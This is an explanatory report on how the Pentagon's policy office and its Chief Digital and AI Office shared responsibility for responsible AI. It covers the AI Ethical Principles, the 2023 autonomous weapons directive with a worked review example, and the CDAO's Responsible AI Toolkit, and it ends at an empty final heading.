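# How the Pentagon's policy office and its Chief Digital and AI Office shared responsible AI

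## What were the two offices, and what job was each given?

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the secondary name Department of War since September 2025, runs the American armed forces. It uses artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from gathering files for promotion boards to picking out objects in surveillance video. "Responsible AI" is what DoD calls its approach to designing, developing, deploying and using these systems in line with the five AI Ethical Principles it adopted in February 2020. From 2022, the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, both on the staff of the Secretary of Defense, shaped that approach. The abbreviation CDAO refers to both the second office and its head.

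The two offices were at different levels of the Pentagon. A handful of senior officials, the Principal Staff Assistants, each run one field on the Secretary's behalf. One is the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, or USD(P), whose office (OUSD(P), or just Policy) handles defense strategy, relations with allies and work with other US agencies. The Emerging Capabilities Policy Office was part of OUSD(P), two levels below the under secretary. The CDAO was also a Principal Staff Assistant. So when DoD's leaders divided up work on AI, they placed the CDAO alongside USD(P) and did not mention the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. A task assigned to "Policy" in a document may have gone to that office or to another part of the same directorate.

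### The Emerging Capabilities Policy Office

Colin Kahl, then the under secretary for policy, created the office, and Michael Horowitz joined DoD in April 2022 to run it. Horowitz was a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who had written *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), about how well militaries adopt new technology. He reported to Mara Karlin, the assistant secretary for strategy, plans and capabilities.

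Garamone (2022), in *Emerging Capabilities Policy Office to Speed Policy Considerations of New Technologies*, reported for DoD's own news service that policy work had sometimes lagged behind the technology, and that Kahl wanted the office to get ahead of the problem. Horowitz's job was to get AI, hypersonic weapons, directed energy and similar technologies into defense strategy, planning guidance and the budget review, and to coordinate with allies on them. His staff also had to work out how these technologies would affect strategic stability, roughly the chance that rivals avoid arms races and unintended wars.

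Ethics was also on the list. DoD requires an extra review for some kinds of weapons, and Horowitz told Garamone that his office would be "managing policy about some of those processes". The obvious example is autonomy in weapon systems, which DoD Directive 3000.09 covers.

The office still favored moving quickly on AI. At a symposium in May 2022, Horowitz called for "responsible speed" (Breaking Defense, *‘Responsible speed’*, 2022). Inside Defense reported that by "responsible" he meant safety and enough testing, above all for AI. He thought that attention to ethics and stability would make the United States stronger, but added, "We just can't let that stop us from being faster."

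In July 2023 DoD merged the office with Policy's Force Development Office. Horowitz became the first deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities, a post he held until August 2024, when DefenseScoop reported his departure. Force Development led Policy's part in the budget process and in the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that steers future budgets. Horowitz explained the merger in January 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). He said much of his staff's work had come to focus on how the future force could adopt new technology "in a safe and responsible way", so it made sense to join them with the people who worked on the budget. A third part of the merged office handled AUKUS, the defense partnership with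 Australia and the United Kingdom. The merger gave AI policy a connection to the budget process but also made it one item in a much larger portfolio.

### The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office

The CDAO was formed through a merger. Its main predecessor was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which DoD set up in June 2018 to move AI from development into operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the JAIC sat under DoD's Chief Information Officer and was responsible for coordinating AI projects worth more than $15 million a year.

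On 8 December 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created the post of Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO), reporting directly to her. CDAO's *Organization* page traces the office to four bodies: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer, and Advana, a data program from the comptroller's office. By law, the Chief Data Officer still had to report through the Chief Information Officer, so Hicks could only "operationally align" the data officer to the CDAO and ask for a change in the law.

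The Chief Digital and AI Office opened on 1 February 2022 with John Sherman as acting head and was fully operating by June. Craig Martell, an executive at the ride-hailing company Lyft, took over as its first permanent chief.

Hicks set out the CDAO's functions in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), her memo for the office's opening day. The first is to "lead and oversee" DoD's strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI. It is followed by removing barriers to adoption, building shared digital infrastructure and spreading proven tools, which fit the usual description of the CDAO as the office for getting AI adopted. Hicks also let the CDAO ask other offices to waive their own rules where these affected its digital projects.

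### The principles both offices inherited

The ethical principles were two years old when the CDAO opened. They came from the Defense Innovation Board, an independent panel that advises the Secretary's office and was then chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, the board was asked for the principles in 2018 and responded on 31 October 2019. The board's supporting study, *AI Principles*, describes two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI experts, two practical exercises with DoD leaders and staff, and 13 meetings of an informal working group that included partner countries.

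DoD adopted the principles on 21 February 2020. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, they cover both combat and non-combat uses. DoD kept the board's five headings but edited the text under them.

| Principle | What DoD committed itself to, in plain words | What the board had proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and stay responsible for how DoD develops, deploys and uses AI | People stay responsible for "outcomes" as well |
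| Equitable | DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would harm people |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology and how it came about, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit | The same understanding, but among "technical experts" |
| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life | Tests of "robustness" where DoD put effectiveness |
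| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and DoD can disengage or switch off one that misbehaves | "Human or automated" shutdown, including for "escalatory" behavior |

Some of these edits are harmless, and widening "technical experts" to the relevant staff arguably makes the requirement stricter. Others loosen the text. "Minimize" is an easier standard to meet than "avoid", and responsibility for using a system is a lighter burden than responsibility for the results. Deleting "escalatory" also removed the five principles' only explicit reference to the danger that an AI system might worsen a crisis, which is Policy's main area of concern.

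The Defense Innovation Board also made twelve recommendations, which contained an early version of the later split between the two offices. The board wanted the JAIC to get the principles into official DoD policy and to sort DoD's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, with more caution for the riskier and less mature ones. It wanted OUSD(P), together with the Office of Net Assessment, to invest in understanding how AI affects competition, deterrence, escalation and strategic stability.

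Hicks turned the principles into a program in a memo that the Department of Defense (2021) issued on 26 May of that year. She restated all five and set six "foundational tenets" for carrying them out:

- governance, meaning oversight and clear guidelines at every level of DoD;
- warfighter trust, which was to come from training, testing and monitoring;
- the AI product and acquisition lifecycle, with tools and guidance for each stage of building or buying a system;
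- requirements validation, so that Responsible AI enters the formal statement of what a new system must do;
- a Responsible AI "ecosystem" of allies, universities, industry and other agencies;
- the AI workforce.

The same memo made the JAIC the coordinator of Responsible AI "strategy, guidance, and policy". It also set up a Responsible AI Working Council, with representatives at the rank of colonel or the civilian equivalent, to draft a plan within 150 days. That plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, came out in June 2022, some eight months late. OUSD(P) was one of sixteen entries on the council's membership list, and Hicks gave it no special role. When the CDAO replaced the JAIC in February 2022, it took over the JAIC's lead role on Responsible AI policy, which OUSD(P) had never held.

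### Who led on what

On the CDAO's opening day, Hicks signed a second memo, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), which separates the new officer's work from that of six other senior officials. It came out two months before Horowitz arrived and is the closest thing to a general agreement between the CDAO and Policy.

USD(P) was to focus on strategy and defense relations, and to advise the Secretary on how AI affects the security environment described in the National Defense Strategy and related reviews. It was also to lead the coordination of technology policy in Policy's existing talks with other countries and in meetings with other US agencies. The CDAO and two other offices would provide technical support for both.

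The most important assignment for Responsible AI appears in the paragraph on the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, where Hicks gave the CDAO the lead on Responsible AI policy and AI assurance policy. Assurance is the work of showing, through tests and other evidence, that a system does what it should and does it safely. She named the research and engineering under secretary and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation as partners, but not USD(P).

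The CDAO did more than implement Policy's decisions. It made the policy on Responsible AI, and on paper it did not have to work with Policy to do so. The Role Clarity memo also put the CDAO in charge of international engagements on AI readiness, data sharing and fast adoption, so the two offices shared foreign relations. Hicks did not explain how to tell a conversation with an ally about technology policy from one about AI readiness, and the same people may well have attended both.

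She also left weapon autonomy out of the memo. OUSD(P) already owned that policy through Directive 3000.09. So Policy did decide the question that most outsiders probably think of first when they hear "military AI ethics", while the CDAO held the general policy on Responsible AI.

Horowitz described the division of work from Policy's side at the CSIS event in January 2024. He said the CDAO was in charge of speeding up AI adoption across DoD, which meant "actually doing AI", connecting the services' separate efforts, and finding efficiencies. Policy led on what DoD wanted AI for, how AI capabilities fitted the National Defense Strategy, and how DoD's work related to the rest of the government's. On many particular policy issues, he said, the two were "left seat, right seat", like two pilots in one cockpit. The published transcript garbles his next remark so that Policy seems to claim the lead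 on adoption. Nextgov's *DOD’s AI adoption efforts are starting to pay off, Pentagon official says* has the version that makes sense, in which he says of the CDAO, "they're in the lead — and should be".

This description comes from an official in one of the two offices, who was speaking in public and had every reason to sound collegial. It does not quite match Hicks's memo, which explicitly gave Responsible AI policy to the CDAO. Horowitz divided the work into purpose and adoption, and did not say where Responsible AI policy belonged. His own office also had a claim to it. The Department of Defense's 2024 slides, *Office of Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, list among the office's missions to "build ethical and responsible policies for DoD use of emerging technologies", which include AI. Nor did strategy belong to Policy alone, since the CDAO released DoD's strategy for adopting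 data, analytics and AI in November 2023. "Left seat, right seat" may therefore have been an accurate description of how the offices shared the work.

Hicks meant the memo to be temporary. The CDAO was supposed to set out its final roles in a charter by 1 June 2022. The Department of Defense issued that charter, Directive 5105.89, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), on 18 November 2024, almost two and a half years late. Until then, the two-page memo remained the current statement of who led on what.

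The charter, which Hicks approved, cancels the Role Clarity memo and strengthens the CDAO's position. It makes the CDAO the senior official with "primary policy oversight responsibility" for developing and deploying what it calls algorithmic warfare, and for modernization around data, analytics and AI. The CDAO leads both the development and the implementation of AI assurance strategy, guidance and policy, expressly including the application of the AI Ethical Principles and responsible AI practices. The CDAO can also issue DoD instructions that assign duties to other Principal Staff Assistants, including USD(P), provided the drafts go through DoD's normal coordination.

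Only one of the CDAO's listed duties names USD(P). The CDAO must act "in coordination with" USD(P) when it leads international engagements on AI readiness, data sharing and the adoption of "responsible AI capabilities". This gave Policy a formal say in the CDAO's foreign work that it did not have in 2022. But after November 2024, the CDAO's founding documents no longer stated that USD(P) advises on AI and the security environment and leads on technology policy in its own talks. The omission means little, because a charter sets out one official's powers, and Policy's responsibility for strategy and alliances never depended on a memo about the CDAO.

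In its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still cited the charter as the basis for the CDAO's primary policy oversight of AI. By then, DoD had moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering.

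## Which tasks did they share, and how did the joint work run?

The Department of Defense (2022) published the Pathway, its work plan for Responsible AI, in June 2022. The Pathway breaks the six tenets from Hicks's 2021 memo into 64 numbered tasks, called lines of effort. One or more offices of primary responsibility lead each line. The first digit of a line's number shows its tenet, so line 1.4.2 belongs to governance and line 5.3.1 to the "ecosystem" of allies, industry and universities.

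The CDAO coordinated the plan, and the lead offices carried out the tasks. DoD expected the Responsible AI Working Council to keep their work aligned, but the council later lapsed. The CDAO could ask how Policy's tasks were going but could not order Policy to finish them, because the CDAO was USD(P)'s equal.

The CDAO is the sole or first-named lead on about 30 lines, a little under half. OUSD(P) leads three:

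- putting Responsible AI into the Defense Planning Guidance (1.3.2);
- updating Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems (1.4.2);
- engaging allies (5.3.1).

Policy also consults on line 1.4.1, which covers whether warfighting systems need an ethics review. The Pathway assigns these tasks to OUSD(P) as a whole, but they closely match the job Horowitz described for the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in 2022.

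Policy had tasks in only three of the 64 lines, so its role in most of the program was marginal. But those tasks concerned future budgets, weapons and foreign governments, where a change in policy has large effects. The Defense Planning Guidance is classified, so outsiders can't easily tell what came of line 1.3.2. The weapons directive is public and assigns duties to both offices by name, so it is the best example of how they worked together.

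### The weapons directive

DoD first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and was already discussing a rewrite when Horowitz arrived. He confirmed in 2022, in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, that conversations about the directive were "ongoing". Hicks approved the new version on 25 January 2023, seven months after the Pathway came out.

OUSD(P) wrote the new text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under its definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. The central rule is that the design of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use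 of force".

That rule dates from 2012, but the AI provisions are newer. Paragraph 1.2.f requires any AI in these weapons to be consistent with both the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway, and it sets out the five principles in full. The review criteria in paragraph 4.1 repeat the requirement at each of two approval stages. A Policy directive therefore made consistency with the Pathway, a plan the CDAO coordinated, a condition for approving these weapons.

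The directive puts USD(P) in charge of the process. USD(P) oversees policy on weapon autonomy, receives requests for approval, issues guidance on the directive and appoints the chair of a new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. The CDAO's duties are more technical. It monitors and evaluates the AI in these weapons, advises the Secretary about it and issues guidance on testing it. It also sets policy on how programs can show that they follow the AI Ethical Principles and works with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to turn those principles into "concrete, testable requirements".

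### One weapon through both reviews

Suppose the Army wants a small attack drone that circles over an area, uses AI to recognize one model of enemy tank, and strikes any it finds without checking with its operator. The steps the drone would go through are those in the 2023 text.

The Army first has to work out whether the drone needs a senior review. The drone is autonomous because, under the directive, a model of tank is a type of target and not a "specific target group", so choosing the model does not count as choosing the targets. It would be semi-autonomous if a soldier had picked out a particular formation of tanks before launch and the drone homed in only on those. If the Army is unsure, it can ask the Working Group, where the CDAO has a seat.

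Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons, under an operator's supervision, that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against very fast or overwhelming attacks;
- autonomous weapons, also under supervision, that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

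The last three exemptions apply only when the targets are equipment (materiel) rather than people. The Army's drone is an offensive weapon that uses lethal force, so none of the four exemptions applies.

The first review comes before formal development. The Army sends its request to USD(P), "attention to the Director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office". DoD-wide policy rarely names that office rather than just Policy, and this mention came only six months before the merger. The request needs approval from USD(P), the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces.

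They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The drone must also keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get further input from its operator. The Army needs a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing. Because the drone uses AI, the Army also needs plans to ensure consistency with the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway. One might be a plan to measure how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank.

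If all three approve, the Army can develop the drone and test it. The tests must be realistic, include an enemy who adapts, and check for unexpected behavior. They must also confirm that the Army can quickly reprogram the drone's algorithms on new data. The CDAO's testing guidance matters most at this stage, though the office shares responsibility for testing with the under secretary for research and engineering and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

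The second review comes before the Army puts the drone into operational use. USD(P) and the Vice Chairman decide again, but the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining equipment, replaces the research and engineering under secretary. The Army can no longer rely on plans and must have demonstrated that the drone, its controls and its operators' training allow appropriate human judgment. It also needs a completed legal review and a system for spotting changes in the battlefield, the data or the drone's use that could cause failures.

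The AI requirement is looser. The officials verify that deployment and use of the AI "will be consistent" with the principles and the Pathway, which is closer to a promise than a test result. Much therefore depends on what programs must prove under the CDAO's guidance.

If the Army later retrained the approved drone to hunt rocket launchers, or moved it from open desert to cities, the change could be large enough to require both reviews again.

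The CDAO has the general lead on Responsible AI policy, but it is only an adviser on the use of AI in weapons, where the ethical stakes are highest. Its representative can object in the Working Group, and its chief can advise the Secretary directly, but the CDAO is not an approving official at either stage and cannot block a weapon. USD(P) can, because the directive requires all three approvals.

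In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in approvals can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior reviews. The directive does not define urgency or put a time limit on the waiver. The waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the testing rules and the AI Ethical Principles still apply. They also apply to exempt weapons, but no senior panel checks compliance.

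### Objections to the directive

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected that neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who decides. It also pointed out that the new text replaced "shall", a word of legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official said at a civil society briefing that this was not "an intentional change" and that it followed DoD's style guide.

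The objection about the missing definition is a good one, because the directive's glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state" but not the policy's central phrase. Human Rights Watch's objection about who decides is weaker, at least for weapons that go through senior review, because the three approving officials decide. It is much less clear who decides for exempt weapons. The change from "shall" to "will" may well have been innocent, but the drafters used "must" for the senior approvals and could have used it for human judgment too.

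Before the directive's release, Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The directive was meant to set requirements, and the update was meant to give people inside and outside the Pentagon the same understanding of them. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense largely agreed that the rewrite placed no major new limits on autonomous weapons, and they found the flowchart and the Working Group helpful.

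Horowitz and his critics largely agreed about what the directive does but disagreed about whether a demanding review is enough without a firm minimum of human control. A flexible standard has an advantage because a missile-defense gun and a slow drone allow different degrees of human judgment. But it also relies heavily on the reviewers' discretion. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that DoD could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Without even one public example, outsiders cannot tell how much human judgment the reviewers consider appropriate, or how often the CDAO's advice changes a weapon's design.

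### Is the 2023 version still in force?

The January 2023 text was still DoD's policy in June 2026, when President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether DoD met the deadline, and the 2023 version may no longer be in force.

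The memorandum partly indicates what a new version would have to contain. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that respects the chain of command. Two of the five AI Ethical Principles, reliable and governable, have close equivalents there. The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that AI is used lawfully, which overlaps with the "responsible" principle. But it does not mention the AI Ethical Principles or the Pathway, and it has no clear equivalent of "traceable", which requires auditable methods and data. It also does not assign the rewrite to Policy or the CDAO, and a new directive could keep or drop the 2023 arrangement.

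The order worried some members of Congress, including Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, who wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what was going into the update, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Pentagon official told the news site that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the 2023 text expressly allows weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input. It calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which a commander might exercise well before the weapon picks its target.

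Horowitz, by then out of government, told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about an update. He said his team had drafted the directive to adapt to new technology, and he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress should put the central role of human judgment into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee had just endorsed a version of this in its draft defense bill for 2027, which would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported. That would make the standard harder for a future Secretary to remove. But NOTUS noted that the bill did not spell out what that judgment would look like, so Human Rights Watch's main objection would also apply to the law.

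Outside experts mostly argued about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* went further and proposed counting software as an autonomous weapon if it can choose targets and direct other weapons to strike them. It argues that people still think the directive is about drones and missiles, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that commands them.

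This proposal would affect how the two offices divide their work. The 2023 directive applies only to weapon systems, which probably leaves out much of the software that helps staff find and rank targets. The CDAO's general policy on Responsible AI covers such software, but the directive does not require a panel of senior officials to approve the software. Under the wider definition, some of it would need USD(P)'s approval.

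### Work with allies

Both offices dealt with allies, OUSD(P) under line 5.3.1 of the Pathway and the CDAO under the Role Clarity memo. In practice, each office worked through a forum that suited it.

The CDAO's international forum was the AI Partnership for Defense, which it inherited from the JAIC. The JAIC started the partnership in September 2020 with defense officials from 13 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel. The people responsible for getting AI into their own armed forces compared ways of putting ethical principles into practice and looked for ways to cooperate on data and AI projects.

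The State Department led work on the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments between governments, and OUSD(P) was its main partner in DoD. The United States launched the declaration in The Hague in February 2023, about three weeks after the new weapons directive, and issued a revised text that November. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by 2024, and their representatives met in Maryland that March to discuss how to carry it out.

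Much of the declaration resembles the AI Ethical Principles. Governments that endorse it commit to minimizing unintended bias, giving military AI explicit and well-defined uses, testing it throughout its life, and being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Policy and the State Department were promoting abroad much the same standards that the CDAO was supposed to put into practice at home. If the CDAO's tools and tests worked, American diplomats could show them to other governments; otherwise, the United States would be asking those governments for more than it had managed itself.

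Under the directive, USD(P) also approves DoD's position on selling or transferring autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to other countries. The directive lists no role for the CDAO in that decision.

The declaration's current status is uncertain. It has no legal force, so it depends on governments continuing to work on it. The June 2026 memorandum does not mention it. The White House told the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for engaging allies on AI, but that strategy was to address threats from foreign AI, not shared rules for military use.

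## How did the CDAO turn the principles into tools and strategy?

In November 2023 the CDAO released two products meant to apply the AI Ethical Principles to daily work. The Responsible AI Toolkit was for teams working on a single AI system, and the Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy was for DoD as a whole. A second toolkit, for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), followed in December 2024.

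### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The toolkit is a public website with a long list of questions, a guide to scoring risk and a catalog of software. The launch notice, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), describes it as a "key deliverable" of the Pathway, which had called for such tools. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division built the toolkit with the Responsible AI Working Council and experts from universities, industry and government, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit*. Matthew Johnson, then the CDAO's acting chief of Responsible AI, was its chief architect.

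CDAO built on earlier work. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DoD, started applying the principles to its own prototypes in March 2020 and published guidelines in November 2021, according to its *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* also credits the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an engineering standard on ethics in system design. Johnson's team read each principle closely to list the tools it would require, then compared that list with what was on the market to see where no suitable tool existed yet.

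The toolkit is meant for users ranging from program managers and lawyers on a large purchase to one person writing software for their own unit. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* explains that each question has labels for who does the work, who approves it and who needs to be consulted, so a data scientist can hide the contracting questions. The toolkit marks some questions as "gates", which a team should settle before moving to the next stage. But each project decides what counts as passing, and the toolkit is voluntary, with no legal or policy authority of its own, so a team can fail a gate and carry on.

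### One project through the six steps

The main part of the toolkit is the SHIELD assessment, named after the initials of its six steps. Suppose the Air Force wants software that uses sensor data to predict which hydraulic pumps on its transport aircraft will fail, so that mechanics can replace them in time. The project and its answers are invented, but the questions come from CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*.

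In the first step, Set Foundations, the team identifies the relevant laws and policies, the people affected, the root cause of the problem and the limits of intended use. It might write: "Pumps fail between inspections and ground aircraft. The software tells mechanics which pumps to check first. Nobody may use it to justify skipping an inspection." This follows from the "reliable" principle, which requires explicit, well-defined uses.

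The team does most of its writing in the next stage, Hone Operationalizations. It turns a general need (mechanics must have time to order a new pump) into a specification, such as predicting nine in ten failures at least 50 flight hours ahead. It also decides which mistake is worse, a missed failure or a needless replacement. The CDAO asks at this stage whether AI suits the task, since replacing every pump after a fixed number of hours might work just as well.

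The team then lists its Statements of Concern, short notes on risks or opportunities that it will track for the rest of the project. One sample in CDAO's *examples of statements of concern* is "open-source components in the system will go out of date". The pump team might write that the model could miss failures at desert bases because most of its training data came from milder climates. It would also record how likely and how serious the problem is, a remedy (collecting desert records) and a measure (missed failures at each base). This concern falls under the "equitable" principle, which covers unintended bias in AI generally and so applies to data about equipment as well as data about people. The team also fills in a data card, a record of where the data came from and how people labeled it, which supports the "traceable" principle.

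In the third step, Improve & Innovate, the team carries out its remedies and builds or buys the system. If the team buys it, the CDAO wants the contract to cover documentation, usage rights and access for auditing. The team would also record whether the vendor or the Air Force is accountable if a pump fails after the software has cleared it. The audit clause applies the "traceable" principle, and the agreement on accountability applies the "responsible" principle.

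Evaluate Status is the testing step. The team feeds the model noisy readings, data from a broken sensor and data that has drifted from its training data. The team then tests the software on the real hardware and checks whether mechanics understand the warnings. The test report, which lists missed failures by base, is the evidence for the "reliable" principle.

Log for Traceability covers what happens when something goes wrong. The CDAO asks about incident reports, root-cause analysis, audits and whistleblower protection. The team might write that a mechanic who finds a missed failure files a report, and that a named engineer has ten days to explain it. The reporting trail supports "traceable", and naming the engineer supports "responsible".

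The last step, Detect via Continuous Monitoring, runs until the Air Force retires the software. The team could set a rule that if the model misses more than one failure in five over a month, the squadron switches it off and returns to fixed replacement dates. Setting that rule in advance puts the "governable" principle into practice. The team would also plan to retrain the model when a new supplier's pumps arrive.

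### The risk guide and the tools list

SHIELD involves judging how serious each risk is, and the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR) offers a way to do that. It sorts risks into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. A second scheme sets the order in which to address them: data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation. Data comes first because good engineering at later stages can't make up for bad data.

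The team scores a risk by picking one of four bands of probability, from "very unlikely" (up to about 20%) to "very likely" (above about 80%), and one of four levels of consequence, from minor to extreme. A matrix converts the pair into a number. In an example from CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, a likely risk with extreme consequences scores 12, which falls to 4 once a remedy makes the risk very unlikely. Both scores are consistent with multiplying two ratings from 1 to 4.

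On that reading, the desert problem would start at 9 (likely, major) and drop to 6 (unlikely, major) after the team adds desert data. The CDAO gives an example threshold that requires every risk to score below 6. The pump software would narrowly miss it, so the team should refer the decision to someone more senior.

The team also adds up the scores under each factor. If a second AI system depends on the first, part of the first system's risk carries over. For example, if the first system has a social score of 7 and the dependency is 30%, the second system's social score rises by 2.1.

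These decimals look more exact than they are. The team estimates the 30%, and the total depends on how many risks the team lists, so a careless team can look safer than a thorough one. The scoring is more useful for comparing one system before and after a fix than for comparing two projects. The CDAO also warns that the guide's questions are not pass-or-fail criteria or permission to operate.

The CDAO's *RAI Tools List* has about 70 open-source programs for the jobs that SHIELD identifies. One kind flags inputs unlike anything in the training data, which would help the pump team notice when the model's output is unreliable. The CDAO offers the programs as illustrations and does not endorse them. A team still has to get each one through DoD's normal software approval, and the CDAO expected to replace many of them with DoD's own.

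### The generative AI version and the toolkits in 2026

The CDAO launched the generative AI version of the toolkit on 11 December 2024 to put DoD's guidelines on generative AI into practice. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the new toolkit shares the first one's structure and much of its content, and also follows a project stage by stage. The CDAO changed some questions, wrote new ones, and added 33 tools and a prescreening guide that helps a team decide whether generative AI fits the job.

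CDAO officials told GAO that a generative AI toolkit was among the priorities that kept the Working Council from meeting from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). So the CDAO was producing guidance for the military services while the forum where they could discuss it was not meeting.

Work on the main toolkit continued into 2025. The slides *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025) show a "rapid deployment" version with only the most essential questions, and a portal where teams can share tools and documents. The site still used the original name in February 2026, but by August the CDAO had renamed the product the *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*.

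The new description is almost the same as the one in CDAO's *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit*. It still refers to the AI Ethical Principles, but it replaces "responsible AI best practices" with "AI assurance best practices" and drops a phrase about addressing "ethical considerations". The CDAO promises continuous updates, but in August 2026 its page on AI assurance read only "Coming Soon". *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in February the CDAO had filled three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions. The main toolkit is available and officially maintained, though probably by very few people. The CDAO said in 2024 that it would merge the generative version's contents into the main web application, but no public record shows whether it did.

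### The 2023 Adoption Strategy

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) replaced the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy. The first emphasized central infrastructure for building AI, links with DoD's researchers, and international leadership in military ethics and AI safety. The second aimed to make data easy to find, share and trust. According to Nextgov's *DOD’s new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption* (2023), Hicks said the new strategy also accounted for recent advances in industry, including generative AI and decentralized data management.

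Its overall aim is "decision advantage", which covers things like understanding the battlefield, planning forces, striking targets quickly and keeping equipment supplied. The pump software would count toward the last of these. The strategy has six goals:

- improve the quality and management of data;
- deliver useful systems for both office work and combat;
- strengthen governance and remove policy barriers;
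- invest in infrastructure that different parts of DoD can connect;
- work more closely with industry, universities, other agencies and allies;
- hire, train and keep people with digital skills.

A pyramid called the "AI Hierarchy of Needs" ties the goals together. Quality data is at the base, analytics is in the middle, and Responsible AI, supported by testing and assurance processes, is at the top. The pyramid has no separate layer for AI, so all of DoD's AI is supposed to be Responsible AI. The strategy repeats the commitment to the five principles and refers readers to the Pathway for details, but it doesn't add a new ethical test.

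The strategy also approaches risk differently from the toolkit. DoD would manage technical risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment" and learning, while a team using SHIELD writes down what could go wrong before building anything. The two approaches can be combined, since SHIELD ends with monitoring. Learning by deployment is sensible for improving a pump predictor that mechanics double-check, but much worse for finding faults in a system that helps choose targets.

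The CDAO led implementation through the CDAO Council, a group of senior officials from across DoD. Each part of DoD had 60 days to name an office responsible for the strategy and could then set its own pace. In March 2024 the CDAO issued implementation guidance with procedures for reviewing the strategy every year and choosing performance measures. GAO had recommended both in March 2022 and closed those recommendations based on the new documents. This confirms that DoD designed the procedures, but doesn't show whether the reviews led to any changes.

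### What part did Policy have?

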